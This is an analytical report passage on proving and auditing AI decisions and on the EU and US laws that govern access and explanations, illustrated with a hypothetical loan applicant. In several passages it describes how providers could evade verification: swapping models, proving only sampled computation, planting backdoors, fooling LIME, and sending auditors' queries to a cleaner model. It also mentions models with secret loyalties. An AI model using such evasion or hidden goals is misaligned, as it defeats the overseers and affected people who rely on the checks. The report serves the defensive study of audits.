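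By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's top choice after the input text. This suits a yes-or-no verdict on a short file. If the model also writes a paragraph of reasons, the bank needs an optional setting that checks every token by a looser standard. A Sable proof covers the entire reply, including any random choices among possible words. But Solberg warns that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are public.

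Both systems prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic rounds slightly differently from one run to another. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On tests of knowledge and mathematics, Sable's versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A bank would have to use the whole-number version for both decisions and proofs, because some borderline verdicts wouldn't match if it used the original for decisions.

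### Checking only part of the computation

A provider can avoid most of the computing time by proving less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals those along one path through the network and the weights used along it. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model's output. The faster method checks only that path and discloses some of the weights.

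Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a whole-number version is not the model that companies actually run. Song's system leaves the ordinary model as it is and proves a random sample of its calculations, allowing for small rounding differences. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k samples all miss it is

(1 − σ)^k

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, the chance that a false proof passes is 1 in 2^105. The chance has to be that small because a dishonest provider could generate a vast number of proofs and submit one that happened to pass. Even after 2^64 attempts, the chance of success would be about one in two trillion.

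The weakness is in the choice of σ. At the default of 0.5, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the words, in every response and still pass. Lowering σ to 0.1 takes 691 samples instead of 105, and the proof then needs about 6.6 times as much computation. Song designed the system to catch companies that substitute a cheaper model, which usually makes most of the computation wrong. It would not protect Smith, because his verdict may be one word in a reply of several hundred, and Song says the system isn't guaranteed to catch such small changes.

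### Proofs about fairness and explanations

A bank can also prove that its model has a particular property. Kroll and colleagues' example is a proof that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different.

Godinot and colleagues describe three later systems. The system by Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023) proves that a provider trained a decision tree fairly. ZKAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024), lets people audit a model without seeing it or its data. The system by Franzese and colleagues (2025) certifies fairness on the data a model receives in use. This matters because a bank that proves a small demographic parity gap on a dataset it chose may have a much larger gap among its real applicants. All three systems need the provider to run the cryptographic software, and Godinot and colleagues warn that this can require a lot of computing power.

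*ExpProof* (2025) describes how a provider can prove that it computed a LIME explanation correctly. The bank commits in advance to the model's weights and to a random value, and it publishes LIME's settings. When Smith applies, the random value determines the altered copies of his record, so the bank can't rerun LIME with new copies until it gets a convenient reason. The proof covers both the verdict and the explanation.

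ExpProof checks the result of LIME's search for the best formula, because proving every step of the search would waste computation. The bank supplies its formula and a second calculation that gives a lower bound on the error of any formula, where the error includes LIME's penalty for complexity. If the bank's formula has an error of 0.132 and the lower bound is 0.130, the formula's error is at most 0.002 above the lowest possible error.

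### Proof of training

A proof of training links a finished model to a declared procedure and dataset. The most direct approach is to prove every training step. VeriLoRA does this for fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to a model. Xia and colleagues report that for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, each step took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours.

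*zkLLMPoT* (2026) requires much less computation because it proves only that a committed model reaches a claimed score on text that the auditor chose. Despite the phrase "proof of training" in its title, it does not show how the provider made the model. The proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text, and this time does not depend on how long the training lasted.

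A proof of every step would block the white-box backdoors that a supplier plants by tampering only with the random numbers, as long as the supplier can't control those numbers. Kroll and colleagues suggest combining random numbers from several parties who distrust each other, possibly including the people affected by the decisions. The result is unpredictable if at least one party contributes a truly random number.

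Chou and colleagues point out that such a proof certifies only that the training run was possible. It would be just as valid for a model trained on false records, or for one that a bank picked from 600 because that model refused Smith. Exposing that choice would require a proof for every model in a registered search plan, which would take roughly 600 times as much computation.

### Other evidence, and whom one has to trust

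Running a program on secure hardware is much faster than producing a cryptographic proof. The program runs in a protected part of a chip, and the chip signs an attestation that identifies the software it loaded. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a related use, in which only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read a customer's data. Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip's maker. Song adds that they also have to trust the chip's internal software and its resistance to attacks that infer secrets from physical signs such as timing. A bank's auditor can still rely on the attestation more than on the bank's own word, because the chip maker has no interest in Smith's loan.

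An auditor can also test for substitution from outside by sending the same queries to the provider and to a reference copy of the model. This works poorly when substitution is rare. If a provider sends 2% of requests to another model, and that model's verdicts differ in 5% of cases, only one query in 1,000 will show a difference. An auditor who sends 100 queries has about a 10% chance of seeing one. If the bank substitutes a model for Smith alone, the auditor's own queries will never reveal it.

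Fingerprints of a model's internal activity are more sensitive, but Song notes that checking them requires the weights, the full input and the random seed. Rerunning the computation elsewhere has similar requirements. Several parties can rerun it and settle any disagreement, provided at least one is honest and the arithmetic is exactly reproducible.

Signatures establish who made a statement. A bank can sign a receipt naming the model it used, which stops it from later naming a different one, but the receipt may have been false from the start. An independent auditor can test a particular version of a model and sign it, and a customer who downloads that version can check that the file matches. Smith can't do this with a model on the bank's computers, so he would also need an attestation or a proof that the bank ran the signed version.

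Ordinary logs are weak evidence because, as Kroll and colleagues warn, anyone with access can rewrite them. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short value computed from the previous entry. Changing an old entry changes every later value, so anyone who kept a recent value can detect the change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend protected logs for the systems that train AI models, with auditable records of which data developers used and where it came from. A protected log can still contain entries that were false when written. It can also omit a decision, so Smith should check that his is in it.

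| Evidence | What one has to trust |
|---|---|
| Signed receipt | The provider's word at the time |
| Signed model version | The signer's tests, and that the provider runs this version |
| Secure hardware | The chip's maker, its software and its physical security |
| Comparison with a reference copy | That the provider treats test queries like any others |
| Fingerprints of internal activity | A checker who holds the weights and the inputs |
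| Rerunning by several parties | At least one of those parties |
| Tamper-evident log | Whoever wrote the entries, and someone who kept an earlier value |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptographic assumptions and the checking software |

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof about a tampered model can still be valid. If the bank commits to a model with a backdoor, it can truthfully prove that the model approved an application containing the trigger. Kroll and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. A proof that the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road would have been correct, but it would not have revealed the cheating. If ICE had published commitments to its scoring rules, outsiders could have seen that the rules changed in June 2017, but not how, and each recommendation to detain would have come with a valid proof. Kroll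 and colleagues stress that proving a program follows its specification does not make the specification lawful.

The inputs may be false as well. Smith can recognise a wrong income but not a wrong entry from a credit bureau. The bureau could sign the data it supplies, which would stop the bank from altering them, but Smith would then have to trust the bureau. A fairness proof has the same problem if the bank assigned people to the wrong groups.

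ExpProof doesn't prevent the attacks that mislead LIME. If the bank has altered its model to fool LIME, the proof will certify the misleading explanation and could make it more convincing. If a supervisor can override the model, as at ICE, a proof of the model's recommendation doesn't cover the final decision.

Proof software can have faults. These systems work with remainders after division by a fixed number. If that number were 101, 60 + 50 would equal 9, and a system that didn't check for this would accept 9 as the sum. Solberg prevents this by proving limits on the size of every quantity. For FlashProve, Anthropic published proofs of the protocol that a computer can check, but Pogorelec reports that the company doesn't promise that the paper, the protocol and the running code all match. A fault in the checking program could cause it to accept a false proof, and a fault in the proving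 program might expose the weights.

A bank could attach proofs to most of its decisions and blame a technical failure for the rest. Cryptography can't force it to produce a missing proof, so a dishonest bank would have an incentive to tamper with the decisions it leaves without proofs.

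## What explanations, records and access the law requires

Many ways of detecting tampering depend on information that the bank holds, so it matters what the law lets Mr Smith, a court or an auditor demand. A law can require a reason for a decision, a faithful reason, or the means to check the reason given. A bank can meet the first requirement with a misleading explanation. The second makes a misleading explanation illegal but doesn't help anyone detect it.

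In the European Union, the main laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024, which takes effect in stages. The United States has long-standing rules on credit refusals and newer state laws on the largest AI developers. The table gives their status in December 2026.

| Rule | In effect | What it requires | Tampering it could expose |
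|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, information about automated decisions | Yes | A faithful reason, and the means for authorities to check it | False reasons, altered inputs |
| AI Act, right to an explanation | Since August 2026, but possibly without effect until December 2027 | A reason | A false account of the model's role, if someone can check it |
| AI Act, logs | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Part of the means to check | Changes to a model after its release |
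| AI Act, protection against poisoning | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Security measures | Tampering by outsiders |
| AI Act, evaluation of general-purpose models | Since August 2026 | The means for the European Commission to check | False answers to auditors, hidden purposes |
| US rules on refused credit | Yes | A faithful reason | Reasons that name factors the model didn't use |
| Illinois audits | From 2028 | A yearly outside check | Depends on the auditor's access |

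### A refused phone contract in Austria

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, identified in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered it to tell her more, Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected the rest.

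In 2019 the court ruled that CK had not received enough information. The company disclosed nothing more, but the Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that it had complied. CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court, which asked an expert what CK needed to know. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) lists the expert's answer: the personal data behind each factor, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert said the company should also supply the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify this information.

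Suppose the formula averages three factors and CK's values were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, so her score should be 0.5. If the company had given her 0.3, she would know that it had changed the result or misdescribed the formula. If the list of other people's scores included the values behind them, she might also find someone with her three values and a different score, which would suggest a hidden factor. These checks would not show whether the company had picked its formula from many candidates to get a result it wanted.

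The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on the case in February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. This requires the company to give a faithful reason. The Court added that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested that companies could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can be true and still leave out the feature that mattered most.

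CK could understand a short explanation without being able to check it, and the formula she would need to check it might mean little to her. The ruling on trade secrets partly solves this problem, because the formula can reach someone able to test it even if CK never sees it. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A country can't deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law did.

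This takes persistence. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the 2019 judgment and left the Vienna court to decide the dispute.

The GDPR also entitles people to a copy of their data, so Smith could find out whether the bank had recorded the wrong income. But the right to information about the logic behind a decision is guaranteed only when the decision is based solely on automated processing. A bank could try to avoid giving that information by having an employee approve each refusal.

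### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The AI Act covers some decisions that a person helps make. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, anyone significantly affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" if they consider the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits.

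Smith would make his demand to the bank, even if another company had built the model. The bank might then pass on a false reason in good faith. The article does not expressly require accuracy, though a court could reasonably hold that a false explanation isn't meaningful. The article also gives Smith no right to the model, the data or the records he would need to check the explanation.

The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, and other laws can restrict it. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar one. That seems correct for fully automated refusals. The right could matter more when an official makes the final decision but nearly always follows the model.

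The law's wording doesn't settle when Article 86 takes effect. The artificialintelligenceact.eu page *Article 86* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, along with the main duties for those systems. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those dates. Smith could reply that lawmakers postponed other articles but not Article 86.

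Before the amendment passed, Soares (2026) warned in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the delay could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the rules, because the Act is not retroactive. Under the adopted text, a bank can keep using a type of system that was on the market before the deadline without new obligations, as long as its design doesn't change significantly, so the bank would have a reason to describe every change as minor.

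### Logs and protection against poisoning

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the logs must help people identify risks and "substantial modifications", which are unplanned changes that affect a system's purpose or its compliance with the Act. If such a rule had covered the US immigration tool, its logs might have helped an inspector find out when the tool lost its release option.

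The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, such as those that match faces against a database. Their logs must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. It has no such list for loan models, so a developer might design a log that omits Smith's exact application, the version of the model or the score, all of which an auditor would need to rerun his case. The article also doesn't require tamper-evident logs or a record of the models a developer trained and rejected.

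*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning (manipulating the training data) and model poisoning (manipulating ready-made components used in training).

This duty could help against a dishonest data contractor, but a bank that edits its own model is not an unauthorised third party. The duty also doesn't fit well when the imagined company Snoogle sells a bank a loan model containing a backdoor, because Snoogle, as the developer, is both the company that tampered with the model and the one required to protect it.

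Even an honest developer may be unable to meet the cybersecurity requirement in full. The European Commission's research centre, the JRC (2023), concluded that measures outside the model can sometimes make up for its weaknesses, but that some high-risk systems using emerging technology might not be able to comply. The proofs about undetectable backdoors also suggest this, so controlling the data and random numbers used in training is a more realistic safeguard than inspecting the finished model.

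### The Commission's power to inspect models

The European Commission has the strongest right of access, but only to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to evaluate these models to check whether their developers comply with the Act, if other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Article 92* page adds that the Commission can appoint independent experts, demand access, including to source code, and fine a developer that refuses.

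The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the details in July. The Commission may ask for the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it is running. It can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have. This would let investigators use the white-box tools that researchers have tested on models with hidden purposes.

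The Commission can also make the developer stop logging the Commission's access. A developer that can't see the Commission's queries will find it harder to falsify particular answers, as in the hidden audits that Godinot and colleagues proposed. The developer could still send all the Commission's queries to a cleaner model. To rule this out, inspectors would have to examine the computers that serve customers.

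One gap in the regulation is that its list of the kinds of access doesn't mention training data, which in some experiments was the best place to find a secret loyalty. The list is open-ended, however, and employee-level access might include the data. Another gap is that the developer gets a warning, because each request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the AI Office may discuss the model with the developer beforehand. A developer that had already published a commitment to its model could not then replace the model unnoticed.

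None of this would help Smith if his bank used an ordinary scoring formula, because that isn't a general-purpose model.

### Reasons and audits in the United States

Regulation B requires a US lender that refuses an application to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Its official commentary says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Like the Court of Justice's ruling, this requires a faithful reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

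The commentary also allows more than one way of picking the main factors. A lender can compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants.

| Comparison group | Average for income | Smith's shortfall | Average for time in job | Smith's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 30 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
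| All applicants | 32 | 12 | 25 | 15 |

Income is the main reason under the first method, and time in his job under the second. Letters often list several reasons, so Smith might see both, but the lender has some legal freedom to choose which comes first. An applicant who wants to check the reasons isn't given the formula or the averages.

In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes these rules, proposed to stop treating a lending practice as discriminatory solely because of its effects on different groups. The proposal would leave the duty to give reasons unchanged but remove one legal use of the statistics that auditors collect.

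Chou and colleagues looked at what auditors can obtain in ten settings, including insurance, hiring, credit scoring, forensic DNA analysis and bail. Every setting required some documentation. In most, regulators or courts could ask to test the model, and most allowed requests or court orders for training data or code. An auditor with the data and code can detect an edited model, but someone first has to suspect a problem and ask for them.

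Some rules require a statistic instead. In New York City, audits of hiring tools must report the impact ratio, which is the least favoured group's selection rate divided by the most favoured group's. Under a federal guideline, a ratio below four-fifths can be a sign of discrimination. If a tool selects 120 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, the ratio is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. A company could raise the ratio to 0.80 by falsely reporting that the tool selected six more women. Publishing the ratio is therefore useful only if the auditor can verify the answers behind it.

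Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law of its kind. The law doesn't entitle Smith to a reason. An auditor who could read a developer's training data might find a secret loyalty in a language model that a bank later uses, but one who saw only the developer's documents probably would not.

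### Whether explanations are worth requiring

Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, that post-hoc explanations can't achieve what lawmakers want from them. Since explanation methods disagree and usually none is uniquely correct, a bank can choose a convenient explanation, and an applicant who wants to contest the decision can't prove that another was better. Bordt and colleagues want lawmakers to state what explanations are meant to achieve, since other measures can often achieve it better.

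The case for a right to an explanation is that people can do very little without a reason. A business manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) calls this right a central pillar of responsible AI, because people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. An explanation also commits the bank to a stated reason. If the letter to Smith gives his income as the reason and a court later learns that the model never used income, the letter becomes evidence against the bank.

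Bordt and colleagues are right that an explanation shouldn't count as proof of how a model works. But their argument is weaker against the part of the Court of Justice's standard that concerns which of CK's data the company used. That is a matter of fact, even if nobody can say objectively which factor mattered most. A law that requires a company to disclose which data it used, and lets an authority check the answer, avoids much of the ambiguity that Bordt and colleagues describe.

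### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies have good reasons to keep some details from the public. A competitor could copy a published formula, and applicants could learn to game it. These risks justify restricting who sees the formula, as the Court's procedure does, but not withholding it from everyone outside the company, because then only the company could check its own explanation.

The security objection is stronger for a large language model, whose weights are valuable and possibly dangerous if misused. Every outside expert who receives them could leak them. The European Commission requires its experts to maintain security protocols and keep business secrets confidential, and it considers their financial ties to developers. But a developer that has switched off its logs at the Commission's request would find it harder to trace a leak. Inspecting the weights on the developer's own computers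 would reduce the risk, but the inspectors would then have to trust those computers more.

EU lawmakers accepted part of the objection about cost, as a reason to delay the high-risk duties rather than drop them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, says that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

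The cost also varies greatly between measures. Storing Smith's application, his score and the version of the model takes a few kilobytes, so it costs a bank little. Outside experts may need weeks to examine a language model, and a large developer can afford their work more easily than a small lender can.
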